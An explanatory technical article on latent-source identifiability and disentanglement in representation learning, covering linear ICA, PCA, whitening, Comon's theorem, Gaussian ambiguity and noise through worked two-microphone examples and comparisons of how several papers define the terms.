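# Disentanglement and identifiability of latent sources in representation learning

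## What are latent sources, and what does it mean to recover them?

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as sound recordings or images, into sets of numbers, called representations, that are easier to work with. Much of the field's theory assumes that a modest number of hidden quantities produced the data. These are called latent sources, or factors, and "latent" means that nobody measures them directly. A photograph of a red car, for example, depends on the type of object, its colour, its position and the lighting. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) compares the process behind such a picture to a renderer, a program that takes these quantities as inputs and outputs the image.

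Recovering the sources means working back from the data to the quantities that produced them. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, call this disentangling when the aim is only to separate the sources, and identifying when the aim is also to recover the probability distribution of each source. The underlying problem is older than machine learning. In a 1950 paper quoted in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026), Koopmans and Reiersøl asked whether only one structure in a given model could have generated the observed distribution.

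### Two speakers and two microphones

The standard example is a room in which two people talk at once while two microphones record them. As Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, set it up, each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on how far each speaker stands from it. Write z_1 and z_2 for the voices at a given instant and x_1 and x_2 for the recordings. With one set of weights that Hyvärinen and Oja use for illustration,

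x_1 = 2z_1 + 3z_2
x_2 = 2z_1 + z_2.

The four weights form the mixing matrix A, so we can write the two equations as x = Az. Each column of A belongs to one speaker. The first column, (2, 2), gives the strength of the first voice at the two microphones, and the second, (3, 1), gives that of the second voice. If z_1 = 1 and z_2 = 0.5, the microphones record 3.5 and 2.5. Anyone who knows A can recover the sources from the recordings using z_1 = (3x_2 − x_1)/4 and z_2 = (x_1 − x_2)/2, which give back 1 and 0.5. But the listener has the recordings and does not know A.

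The general form is x = f(z), where z is the set of sources z_1, ..., z_d and f is the mixing function, which the neural-network literature often calls the decoder. In the room example, f is linear. In the renderer example it is not, because sliding the car sideways changes thousands of pixels in no fixed proportion to the distance moved. The theory usually assumes that f is invertible, so two different settings of the sources never produce the same observation. A learned representation is then a function g that maps x to d numbers and serves as a candidate inverse of f. If g equals the true inverse, its outputs are the sources.

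Hyvärinen and Oja leave time delays and measurement noise out of this set-up. Omitting noise matters more because, if the recordings are noisy, even knowing A exactly is not enough to recover the exact sources.

A model also needs a source distribution, the probability distribution from which z is drawn. The distribution of a single source is its marginal. A source's variance measures its spread as the average squared distance of its values from their mean. A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve that its mean and variance determine completely. Sources are independent when knowing the value of any one gives no information about the others, or equivalently, when their joint density is the product of their marginal densities.

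Mixing independent sources normally produces dependent recordings. Suppose the two voices are independent and each is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives it a mean of zero and a variance of one. Plotted against each other, the voices fill a square and the recordings fill a slanted parallelogram. If x_1 reaches its maximum of 8.66, both voices must be at their maximum, so x_2 must be 5.20.

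### What the observations can settle

A learner observes many values of x but never a value of z, so even with unlimited data it can learn at most the distribution of x, meaning which observations occur and how often. A mixing function and a source distribution together determine this distribution, so *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) treats the pair as the unknown. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give exactly the same distribution of x. No amount of data can distinguish such models, however different their sources are.

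The simplest case is a coin, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) model in two ways in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. In the first, the only unknown is the probability of heads, and enough flips reveal it. In the second, a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance), then prints "heads" if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. The printed results can therefore determine the ratio, but not μ or σ individually.

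Let θ stand for everything unknown in a model, and P_θ for the distribution of observations it implies. The model is identifiable if P_θ = P_θ′ always implies θ = θ′, meaning that no two different settings of θ are observationally equivalent. By this definition, the first coin model is identifiable and the second is not.

### Order, sign and unit

The two-microphone model also fails that strict standard, and no method could fix this. Each row below describes a different model of the room, and all of them yield the same recordings at the instant considered above.

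| Change to the model | Columns of A | Sources at that instant | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) and (3, 1) | 1 and 0.5 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| Swap the speakers | (3, 1) and (2, 2) | 0.5 and 1 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| Flip the sign of z_1 | (−2, −2) and (3, 1) | −1 and 0.5 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| Double z_1 | (1, 1) and (3, 1) | 2 and 0.5 | 3.5 and 2.5 |

The agreement holds at every other instant too, because each change to a source comes with an exactly compensating change to its column. The order of the speakers is only a matter of labelling. The sign is also arbitrary. Nelson and colleagues ask, for example, whether the horizontal position of an object in a scene should run from left to right or from right to left. The unit is a free choice, just as a length can be given in metres or feet. If a model allows a constant offset in the recordings, the zero point of each source is free as well.

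Researchers choose the unit of each source by convention. Hyvärinen and Oja subtract the mean from the data and assume that every source has variance one, which fixes the scale but not the sign. The convention can't be used to work out how loud the speakers were, because doubling z_1 in the table quadruples its variance and leaves the recordings unchanged.

Nonlinear mixing allows more changes of this kind. If f may be any invertible function, one can replace z_1 by its cube and have the new mixing function take the cube root before applying f. The same works for every source, with a different invertible function h_i for each. This change, which turns each z_i into h_i(z_i), is called an elementwise reparametrisation. Hyvärinen and colleagues count it, along with reordering the sources, among the ambiguities that nonlinear models cannot resolve. With linear mixing, one cannot replace z_1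 by its cube, because no matrix can take cube roots.

An elementwise reparametrisation keeps the sources separate, but other changes of coordinates can mix them even when the images stay the same. For example, Reizinger and colleagues note that a painter's colour can be written as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness, and both descriptions produce identical images. Hue depends on all three of red, green and blue, so if those three were the true sources, a coordinate holding hue would be entangled, meaning that it depends on more than one source.

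So the useful question is usually which differences remain between observationally equivalent models. A model is identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two observationally equivalent versions differ only by a transformation from that class. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on nonlinear models, calls the strict definition "very restrictive and impractical" and gives linear mixing as an example of the relaxed one, where under suitable conditions the data determine the mixing matrix up to the order and scaling of its columns. That ambiguity is rarely a concern, but one that allowed the two voices to blend into each other would leave them unseparated.

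### Four methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the observed variables with weighted sums of them. The first sum has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest variance possible at right angles to the earlier ones. The resulting components are uncorrelated, meaning no straight-line relationship connects them.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources were independent before they were mixed, and looks for weighted sums of the observed variables that are as statistically independent as possible. A common method is to make each sum as non-Gaussian as possible, because adding independent variables tends to make the total more Gaussian. This approach works only if the source distributions meet certain conditions.

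An autoencoder has an encoder, which maps each observation to a code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to a reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error, often the squared difference from the original. Kanavati and colleagues note that when both maps are linear and the code is shorter than the observation, the best solution spans the same subspace as PCA but need not line up with the individual principal components.

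A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and a decoder that acts as a generative model. It is trained to maximize the evidence lower bound, which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows can never exceed the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. Raising this bound improves reconstruction while keeping the codes close to a source distribution chosen in advance, often a Gaussian.

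PCA finds uncorrelated components, while ICA looks for independent ones, which is a stronger requirement. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. These variables are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0.

All four objectives can be computed from observations alone, so they don't directly measure whether a model has recovered the true sources. If we apply any invertible transformation to a plain autoencoder's codes and its inverse at the start of the decoder, the reconstruction error does not change, even if the transformation mixes all the sources together. Perfect reconstruction alone is therefore no evidence that the code separates the sources.

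### Why unlimited data is the premise

Identifiability concerns the exact distribution of x, which only an infinite sample would reveal. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that it is a property of the model, not the estimation method. The coin examples show that identifiability differs from estimation accuracy. The model of the ordinary coin with a 69% chance of heads is identifiable, but after 100 flips the observed share of heads will typically miss the truth by four or five percentage points. After a million flips of the simulated coin, the ratio μ/σ is known very precisely, but the individual values of μ and σ are as uncertain as they were at the start.

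How much data a method needs is a separate problem. For linear ICA, statisticians have worked out how precise the estimates become as the sample grows. Much less is known for nonlinear models. Reizinger and colleagues, reviewing the theory in 2025, could name only two works that did not assume infinite data. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Jiang (2026) has since derived a required sample size for one family of nonlinear models, which grows in proportion to the number of sources. However, the neural networks in Jiang's simulations did not show the gain in precision that the formula predicts from extra data.

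Imperfect training is a further obstacle to recovering the sources. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability in terms of the settings that minimise the expected loss, and they leave imperfect optimisation outside their theory. Real training stops short of that minimum, and the usual results do not cover how fast it approaches the minimum or how much the random starting point matters. A nearly minimal loss is not a safe substitute for a minimal one, because small differences in loss near the optimum can separate qualitatively different models, as Reizinger and colleagues point out.

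## How does disentangling sources differ from identifying them?

The distinction between separating the sources and also recovering their distributions comes from a footnote by Kanavati and colleagues. They say that identifiability implies disentanglement and that disentanglement does not imply identifiability, but they give no proof, example or reference.

The first implication needs no proof, since recovering the sources and their distributions includes recovering the sources. The second claim is more puzzling, because it is hard to see how anyone could have a source and lack its distribution. Suppose a listener in the two-microphone room has recovered the first voice and so knows its value at every instant. The listener can then count how often each value occurs, and with unlimited data these counts give the voice's distribution.

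Sources are always recovered up to some tolerance. A method outputs a function of the voice, h_1(z_1), so the listener can estimate the distribution of h_1(z_1) from its values. If h_1 can be any invertible function, the listener learns almost nothing about the original distribution, because a suitable h_1 turns a uniform distribution into a normal one. If h_1 can only change the unit, the listener learns the shape of the distribution but not its width. Whether disentangling falls short of identifying therefore depends on which functions h_1 one is willing to ignore, and the footnote doesn't specify them.

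### A definition that ignores scale

The formal definition in the same section of the paper doesn't resolve the question, and it fits the footnote badly. Kanavati and colleagues say a recovered linear transformation can differ from the true one in scale, sign, order or rotation. They regard rotation as by far the worst, because it replaces the sources with weighted sums of them. They call a linear transformation identifiable if it has no rotational ambiguity, so that any two candidates differ only in scale, order and sign. This definition doesn't refer to distributions.

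If a source's scale is unknown, so is part of its distribution. For example, a voice and the same voice at twice the amplitude have different variances but can produce the same recordings. Under the formal definition, a listener who cannot tell which of the two is correct has still identified the voices. On a strict reading of the footnote, the listener has only disentangled them. On a looser reading that ignores scale, the listener has also identified them, but then disentangling and identifying coincide for every linear mixture that can be unmixed, so no linear example supports the footnote's claim that one does not imply the other.

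On the strict reading, orthogonal mixing would permit identification, while general linear mixing would permit only disentanglement. Kanavati and colleagues treat orthogonal mixing separately. In this case, the columns of the mixing matrix are at right angles and have length one. Doubling a source would require halving its column to produce the same mixture, and the column would then no longer have length one. This fixes the scale of each source, so anyone who knows that the mixing is orthogonal can recover the variances along with the sources.

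But the paper does not use the words that way. It says linear ICA guarantees identifiability, even though linear ICA leaves every scale arbitrary. Its abstract also uses both words for a single failure of PCA. When components have equal variances, PCA leaves their rotation arbitrary, so it "cannot identify" their axes and "fails to disentangle" them. The footnote's idea is useful, but the rest of the paper does not depend on it.

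### The matrix, the sources and the distributions

Signal-processing researchers had already divided the problem more finely. Eriksson and Koivunen, in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, study linear mixtures of complex-valued signals, a common way to represent radio transmissions, and define three properties of the model x = Az:

- The model is identifiable if any two mixing matrices that fit the data have the same columns, up to their order and scale.
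- It is unique if it is identifiable and the sources in any two models that fit also have the same distributions, up to order, shift and scale.
- It is separable if some matrix turns the recordings into as many independent outputs as there are sources, and every matrix that does so returns the sources themselves, up to order and scale.

The first property is useful even without the others. For example, an engineer may care only about how a radio channel combines the transmitted signals, which the matrix fully describes.

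When there are more sources than recordings, a model can be unique without being separable. Suppose a third speaker, with column (1, 3), joins the room and there are still two microphones. Voices of 1, 0.5 and 0 then produce recordings of 3.5 and 2.5, but so do voices of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The model is not separable because, even if the mixing matrix is known exactly, there are only two equations for three unknowns. Eriksson and Koivunen prove that such a model can still be unique, roughly when no source contains a Gaussian component, meaning an independent Gaussian variable that is added to the rest of the source. If all three voices are evenly spread, for example, unlimited data determine how each voice is distributed but not its value at a given instant.

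Identifiability can also hold on its own. Eriksson and Koivunen give an example with four non-Gaussian sources s_1 to s_4, two recordings, and two independent Gaussian variables n_1 and n_2, which in the real-valued version need equal variances:

x_1 = s_1 + s_3 + s_4 + n_1 + n_2
x_2 = s_2 + s_3 − s_4 + n_1 − n_2.

One model adds n_1 to the third source and n_2 to the fourth. Another adds n_1 + n_2 to the first source and n_1 − n_2 to the second. The sum and difference of two such Gaussian variables are independent, so all four sources are independent in both models, and the mixing matrix is the same. But the source distributions differ. If s_1 has an upper limit, for example, the first source has that limit in the first model and a Gaussian tail in the second. The data here determine the mixing matrix, but not the sources or their distributions.

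Separability implies uniqueness, and uniqueness implies identifiability, but neither converse holds. Recovering the sources is therefore the strongest of the three properties. It also gives their distributions, because a separating matrix returns each source multiplied by a constant, and the distribution can then be found by counting how often each value occurs. This ordering is compatible with the footnote's, where identifying is the stronger achievement, because the footnote's "identify" already includes recovering the sources, whereas uniqueness does not. The two accounts still differ on whether someone could have the sources but lack their distributions. Under separability, the sources determine the distributions up to shift and scale.

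### The same words in later work

Deep-learning research applied the word "identifiable" to whole generative models. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) notes that training a VAE matches the distribution of x but guarantees nothing about the other distributions the VAE learns. It calls a model identifiable if matching the distribution of x guarantees a match with the joint distribution of x and z, which contains both the source distribution and the link between each observation and its source values. When the mixing is invertible, exact identification in this sense recovers both the sources and their distributions, so it is the closest in meaning to the footnote's "identify".

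Khemakhem and colleagues prove a weaker result. Their model uses an additional observed variable, such as a time index or class label, that changes the source distributions. Their first theorem shows that the sources can be recovered up to elementwise functions followed by an arbitrary invertible matrix, which may blend the sources. They call this a basic form of identifiability. Further conditions usually reduce the matrix to a reordering, but Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen when the sources are Gaussian and the additional variable shifts only their means. Such a model can be identifiable in the basic sense while its learned coordinates remain entangled.

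To rule out models that mix sources together, *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word "disentangled" for a narrower result. In its example, the sources are the positions of a tree, a robot and a ball in a scene. A model that is correct up to an invertible matrix could have one coordinate for the sum of the robot's and the ball's positions. It counts as disentangled only if the matrix matches each coordinate with a single object. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same definition and adds a stricter one for sources that cause one another. The stricter definition also requires the learned model to match the causal mechanisms.

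The doctoral thesis *Identifying Latent Structures in Data* (Lachapelle, 2024) compares two models with mixing functions f and f̂ that give the same distribution of x, and requires that f = f̂ ∘ d ∘ P, where P reorders the sources and d changes each one separately. Disentanglement is then identifiability up to these transformations. The formula restricts the mixing function and does not include the source distribution, which the data determine only as far as they determine d.

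Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, treat "identified" and "disentangled" as synonyms. They illustrate several degrees of recovery with an electrical circuit whose sources are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. One encoder returns 2T, −R, 0.5I and 3V. Another returns tanh T, R³, the cube root of I and sinh V, which keeps the four quantities separate but distorts each one. For example, if T, in suitable units, is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, the values of tanh T are more than eight times as dense at the ends of their range as in the middle. A third encoder multiplies all four quantities by an invertible matrix. Joshi and colleagues say it identifies the sources up to affine maps (a matrix plus a constant shift), but they also call it linearly entangled. The two terms are therefore synonymous only for some classes of transformation.

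In causal models, too, sources can be identified without being fully disentangled. Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, show for one family of models that the data determine the sources up to a layer-wise transformation, and that no further disentanglement is possible.

Some papers define disentanglement without mentioning the true sources. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) call a decoder disentangled if changing one learned coordinate moves the data at right angles to the movement that any other coordinate causes. Horizontal and vertical position have this property, and so do distance and angle from a fixed point. If the true sources are horizontal and vertical positions that are independent Gaussians with equal variances, then distance and angle measured from the mean position are also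 independent of each other, yet each depends on both sources. A representation can therefore pass this geometric test and still be entangled with respect to the true sources. Galperin and Köthe use "identifiability" to mean the ability to learn such a representation reliably, and they look for agreement between training runs. Nelson and colleagues call this agreement statistical identifiability, and they call agreement with the truth structural identifiability. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) makes a similar division, in which identifiability is the question of whether the observations allow essentially one disentangled description.

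| Source | What "identified" means | What "disentangled" means | Does the first imply the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanavati and colleagues, footnote | Sources and distributions recovered | Sources recovered, distributions perhaps not | Yes, by definition |
| Kanavati and colleagues, formal definition | Linear transformation known up to order, sign and scale | Not formally defined | Yes, since no rotation remains |
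| Eriksson and Koivunen | Mixing matrix known up to order and scale of columns | Nearest term is "separable" | No |
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Joint distribution of data and sources known, exactly or up to a class | Used informally for recovering the sources | Only if the class excludes blending |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Model known up to a stated class | Each coordinate matches one source | Only if the class excludes blending |
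| Joshi and colleagues | Sources known up to a stated class | The same as "identified" | Yes as a matter of wording, but not for the affine class |
| Galperin and Köthe | Learned reliably | Coordinates act at right angles | Not necessarily |

### Four possible outcomes

The distinction involves two questions about a learned representation. Does each coordinate depend on a single source, and does it have the same distribution as a source, apart from sign, shift and scale? Two independent voices, each with unit variance, can illustrate all four combinations of answers.

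| Recovered | True voices | Learned coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and distributions | Evenly spread | 2z_2 and −z_1 |
| Sources only | Evenly spread | z_1³ and z_2³ |
| Distributions only | Gaussian | (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and (z_1 − z_2)/√2 |
| Neither | Evenly spread | (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and (z_1 − z_2)/√2 |

In the second row, each coordinate still follows one voice, and a listener could tell from it whether that voice was rising or falling. But the cubed values are no longer evenly spread. They range from −5.2 to 5.2, and half of them lie within 0.65 of zero.

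The last two rows apply the same rotation to different voices. Rotating two independent Gaussian voices of equal variance gives two independent Gaussian coordinates of the same variance, so every distribution matches even though each coordinate is an equal blend of both voices. Rotating two evenly spread voices gives coordinates whose distributions peak in the middle and slope down to either side. These coordinates are also dependent, because the second must be zero when the first reaches its maximum of 2.45. ICA would therefore reject this representation.

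Linear and nonlinear models differ in the second row. A linear method that undoes a linear mixture can only return weighted sums of the sources. If such a sum depends on a single source, it is that source multiplied by a constant, and its distribution has the right shape. So a linear model that disentangles the sources also recovers their distributions, except for shift and scale. With nonlinear mixing, a model can replace the sources with their cubes and have the decoder take the cube roots, and the data may not reveal the substitution. The footnote's claim that disentanglement does not imply identifiability is therefore true for nonlinear models, but for linear models it is true only if an unknown scale counts as an unknown distribution.

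Even in linear models, it is possible to match the distributions without recovering the sources. This happens with the Gaussian voices, and also in the room with three speakers and two microphones, where the listener knows every distribution but has no coordinates that each track one voice.

From here on, disentanglement means that each source has its own coordinate, up to reordering and an invertible function of that source alone. This covers the first two rows of the table. Full identification also requires recovering each source's distribution, up to reordering, sign, shift and scale, and covers only the first row. Eriksson and Koivunen's definition of uniqueness also leaves shift and scale undetermined. Because full identification allows this, linear ICA achieves it whenever it succeeds.

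Whether "identifiable" sources are disentangled or fully identified depends on the class of transformations up to which they are identifiable. If the latents of two models that fit the data perfectly can differ by any invertible matrix, the learned coordinates may be entangled. If they can differ only by reordering and elementwise reparametrisation, a model that fits the data perfectly is disentangled, provided that the true model belongs to the family under study. The sources are fully identified if the latents can differ only by reordering, sign, shift and scale.

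## When do linear mixtures reveal the sources, and when their distributions too?

In the simplest linear case, there are as many microphones as voices and no noise. If two models fit the same recordings, their sources differ only by an invertible matrix and perhaps a constant shift. The remaining ambiguity depends on which matrices keep the sources independent. For most distributions, only matrices that reorder and rescale the sources do this, but far more matrices work when the sources are Gaussian.

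### Why Gaussian sources can rotate

Suppose that both voices in the two-microphone room are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z_1² + z_2²)/2), which depends only on the distance of the point (z_1, z_2) from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance alone, so it leaves the joint distribution alone too. For example, a listener could replace the voices with z_1′ = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and z_2′ = (z_1 − z_2)/√2 and describe the same recordings as

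x_1 = 3.54z_1′ − 0.71z_2′
x_2 = 2.12z_1′ + 0.71z_2′.

The new columns, (3.54, 2.12) and (−0.71, 0.71), are very different from the true ones, (2, 2) and (3, 1). But the new sources are still independent Gaussians with variance one, so the data fit both descriptions equally well. The same is true for any other rotation angle. More generally, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) states that for any number of such sources and any orthogonal matrix Q, the mixing matrices A and AQᵀ give the same distribution of x.

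Counting unknowns shows the same thing. The distribution of zero-mean Gaussian recordings depends only on their variances, here 13 and 5, and their covariance, 7. These three numbers can't determine the four entries of A, so the angle remains undetermined. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this old statistical problem to factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden Gaussian ones.

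Unequal variances do not make Gaussian sources identifiable if the mixing matrix is unrestricted. Suppose z_1 and z_2 are independent Gaussian sources with variances 4 and 1. The combinations u_1 = z_1 + z_2 and u_2 = z_1 − 4z_2 have covariance 4 − 4 = 0. Since jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, u_1 and u_2 can serve as the sources instead. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives this construction for any two Gaussian sources, whatever their variances and however many other sources the mixture contains.

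### At most one Gaussian source

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved that the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns exactly when at most one source is Gaussian. This assumes that the sources are independent, that none is constant, and that A is square and invertible. The sources need not have finite variance.

Comon's result rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, published in the early 1950s. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

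The proof uses the characteristic function of a variable z, which is the average of exp(itz) for each number t. It determines the distribution completely, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs. Its logarithm therefore turns sums of variables into sums of functions. Near t = 0 the logarithm always exists. Let ψ_1 and ψ_2 be the logarithms for z_1 and z_2, and suppose that z_1 + z_2 and z_1 − z_2 are independent. Then for all small t and u,

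ψ_1(t + u) + ψ_2(t − u) = h_1(t) + h_2(u),

where h_1 and h_2 belong to the two sums. Now increase t and u by the same small amount b. The term ψ_2(t − u) does not change, because t − u does not change. Subtracting the old equation from the new one removes it:

ψ_1(t + u + 2b) − ψ_1(t + u) = (a function of t) + (a function of u).

The left side depends on t and u only through t + u. A continuous function of t + u can split into a part for t and a part for u only if its graph is a straight line. So the change in ψ_1 over any fixed step is linear, which makes ψ_1 quadratic, and only Gaussian variables have a quadratic log-characteristic function. With more than two variables, Eriksson and Koivunen repeat the subtraction, removing one term each time. The result may be a polynomial of higher degree, but a 1939 theorem of Marcinkiewicz rules out degrees above two.

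To derive Comon's theorem from this, suppose that two models fit the same recordings and that the sources of the second are z′ = Cz, up to a shift. If each column of C has a single nonzero entry, C only reorders and rescales the sources. Otherwise some source z_j appears in two components of z′, and since those components are independent, z_j must be Gaussian. If no source is Gaussian, this second case is impossible, so the two models' sources differ only by order, scale and shift.

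If exactly one source is Gaussian, it is the only source that two independent outputs could share. Sharing only that source would give the outputs a nonzero covariance, so they could not be independent. Cancelling its contribution would take a second shared source, which would also have to be Gaussian. In the 45-degree rotation above, for example, z_1 adds ½ to the covariance of the two outputs and z_2 subtracts ½.

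By Comon's theorem, the data contain enough information to identify the sources, but a given method may still fail to find them. One popular measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero and variance one is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. The 45-degree mixture of two uniform sources has a value of −0.6, so a search for the direction with the largest absolute kurtosis ends at one of the sources. The search fails when each source is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise √3 or −√3 with equal probability. By Forré's formula for such three-valued sources, the excess kurtosis is exactly 0. Two such sources satisfy Comon's condition, since neither is Gaussian, but every mixture of them also has zero excess kurtosis, so the search cannot distinguish the sources from their mixtures.

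### Orthogonal mixing and distinct variances

PCA uses only variances and covariances, so Comon describes ICA as an extension of it. In one special case, variances and covariances are enough to recover the sources, even Gaussian ones.

Suppose that the columns a_1 and a_2 of the mixing matrix are at right angles and have length one, and that the sources have variances 4 and 1. The variance of the recordings along a direction w of length one is

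4(w·a_1)² + (w·a_2)²,

and the two squares add up to one. The variance is therefore greatest, at 4, when w points along a_1, and least, at 1, when w points along a_2. PCA searches for exactly these directions, so it finds the columns, and it reads off the variances as well. If both sources had variance 4, the expression would equal 4 for every w, and PCA would have no reason to choose one direction over another.

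The trick that worked for unequal Gaussian variances fails here because the mixing is known to be orthogonal. Taking u_1 = z_1 + z_2 and u_2 = z_1 − 4z_2 as the sources would require the mixing columns (4a_1 + a_2)/5 and (a_1 − a_2)/5, which are not orthogonal.

Kanavati and colleagues distinguish three cases for orthogonal mixing. If all the variances differ, PCA recovers every source up to sign. If some are equal, it recovers the others but leaves those with equal variance mixed with one another, so variances of 4, 1 and 1 would give one clean source and two blends. If all are equal, it recovers none. In their illustration, the long axis of a rectangle or an ellipse shows its orientation. A square's variances don't show its orientation, but independence still identifies the directions of its sides. A circle, which represents Gaussian sources with equal variances, looks the same at every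 angle.

In the first of these cases PCA does better than ICA usually can, because it recovers each source with its variance. But this requires a strong assumption about A, which the room doesn't satisfy. The columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) lie at 45 and 18 degrees from the horizontal. If each voice has variance one, PCA returns axes at 30 and 120 degrees, and each component mixes both voices.

### Whitening

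Whitening turns a general mixing problem into an orthogonal one. It multiplies the recordings by a matrix that makes them uncorrelated, with variance one each. For the room with voices of variance one, one suitable choice is

x_1′ = 0.441x_1 − 0.343x_2
x_2′ = −0.343x_1 + 0.834x_2.

Substituting the voices gives a new mixing matrix with columns (0.196, 0.981) and (0.981, −0.196), which are perpendicular and have length one. This follows from whitening, which makes the covariance matrix of the recordings the identity. When the sources have variance one, that covariance matrix also equals A′A′ᵀ, where A′ is the new mixing matrix, and a square matrix with A′A′ᵀ = I is orthogonal.

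After whitening, only a rotation remains unknown, apart from order and sign. Forré calculates that whitening reduces the number of unknowns from k² to k(k − 1)/2 for k sources, or from 100 to 45 for ten sources. ICA algorithms then search for the rotation that makes the outputs as independent as possible. Whitening has already used all the information in the variances and covariances, so the search must rely on non-Gaussian features of the data.

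Whitening also discards scale. If the first speaker talks twice as loudly, the recordings change, but whitening them still gives two voices of variance one, rotated by some angle. The angle alone doesn't reveal which speaker got louder. For a general mixing matrix little is lost, since a louder voice and a larger column of the matrix produce the same recordings anyway. For an orthogonal matrix, whitening can remove information needed to recover the sources. Gaussian sources with variances 4 and 1, for example, are recoverable before whitening but not after, because their joint distribution becomes circular.

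The whitening matrix still contains the variances, so a method can keep them. Kanavati and colleagues build on this idea in a version of nonlinear PCA, an autoencoder with a nonlinear function applied to the code. Their version divides each component by its standard deviation before the function and multiplies by it again afterwards. Unlike ordinary nonlinear PCA, it works on unwhitened data. It can separate non-Gaussian components of equal variance while ordering all components by variance.

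### Recovered sources bring their distributions

Once a method has separated the voices, their distributions follow. Eriksson and Koivunen prove this in a few lines. Let (A, z) and (B, r) be two models of the same recordings, so that Az = Br. If the model is separable, A has linearly independent columns and therefore a left inverse A⁺, a matrix with A⁺A = I. Then

z = A⁺x = A⁺Br,

and because the model is separable, A⁺B can only reorder and rescale. Each source in one model is thus a constant multiple of a source in the other, and the two have the same distribution up to scale. A model with a constant offset adds an unknown shift.

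The equation relates the sources themselves at each instant, not just their distributions. Forré states this explicitly for the noiseless square model, where the sources in two models that fit the recordings agree with probability one after reordering, rescaling and shifting. The argument also covers rooms with more microphones than voices, if the columns of A are linearly independent. With unlimited recordings from any of these rooms, one could learn, for instance, that a voice's values are spread evenly between two limits, and only the limits themselves would remain unknown.

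Complex-valued sources can be an exception to the rule about Gaussian sources. Eriksson and Koivunen assign each complex source a circularity coefficient, which is 0 when its values spread equally in every direction of the complex plane and 1 when they lie on a line. They prove that a linear method can separate even a mixture of Gaussian sources, as long as no two have the same coefficient. Unlike the differences in variance that PCA relies on, differences in circularity cannot be offset by rescaling the columns of A, because multiplying a complex source by a nonzero constant leaves its coefficient unchanged.

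### Gaussian noise

Real microphones add noise, which can be modeled as x = Az + e, where e is Gaussian and independent of the sources, but may be stronger at one microphone than another or correlated between them. The sources then cannot be recovered exactly. For example, with one source and one microphone, if x = z + e, a recording of 1.2 could be 0.9 from the source plus 0.3 from the noise, or 0.2 plus 1.0.

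The mixing directions can still be identified. Forré assumes independent, non-Gaussian sources and a matrix in which no column is a multiple of another. Any two such models of the same recordings then have the same number of sources and the same columns, up to order and scale. The proof rewrites the noise as a few extra Gaussian sources, each with its own column. It then applies a theorem related to Darmois–Skitovich, from a 1973 book by Kagan, Linnik and Rao, by which a source must be Gaussian if its column in one model matches no column in the other. The original sources are not Gaussian, so their columns must match.

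The distributions fare worse. Suppose that the columns of A are linearly independent, and apply the left inverse of A to both models. For each voice, this gives an equation of the form

z + Gaussian noise = λz′ + other Gaussian noise,

where z is the voice in one model, z′ is the same voice in the other, and λ is a constant. The two noise terms can have different variances, and the voices absorb the difference. So one of the two voices, after a change of shift and scale, has the distribution of the other plus an independent Gaussian variable. Nothing in the recordings indicates how large that Gaussian part is.

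Suppose a source is uniformly distributed on [−1, 1], and one microphone records it as x with added Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. We can move some of the Gaussian variance from the noise into the source. Independent Gaussian variables with variances 0.2 and 0.3 add up to one with variance 0.5, so every row below gives exactly the same distribution of x.

| Gaussian variance in the source | Noise variance | Total variance of the source | Chance that the source lies outside [−1, 1] |
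|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 28% |

The source in the top row has a flat density with sharp edges, while the one in the second row has rounded edges and no upper limit. The source accounts for 40% of the recording's variance in the top row, 64% in the second and all of it in the bottom row. Even with unlimited recordings, a listener cannot tell whether the microphone is noisy or noise-free.

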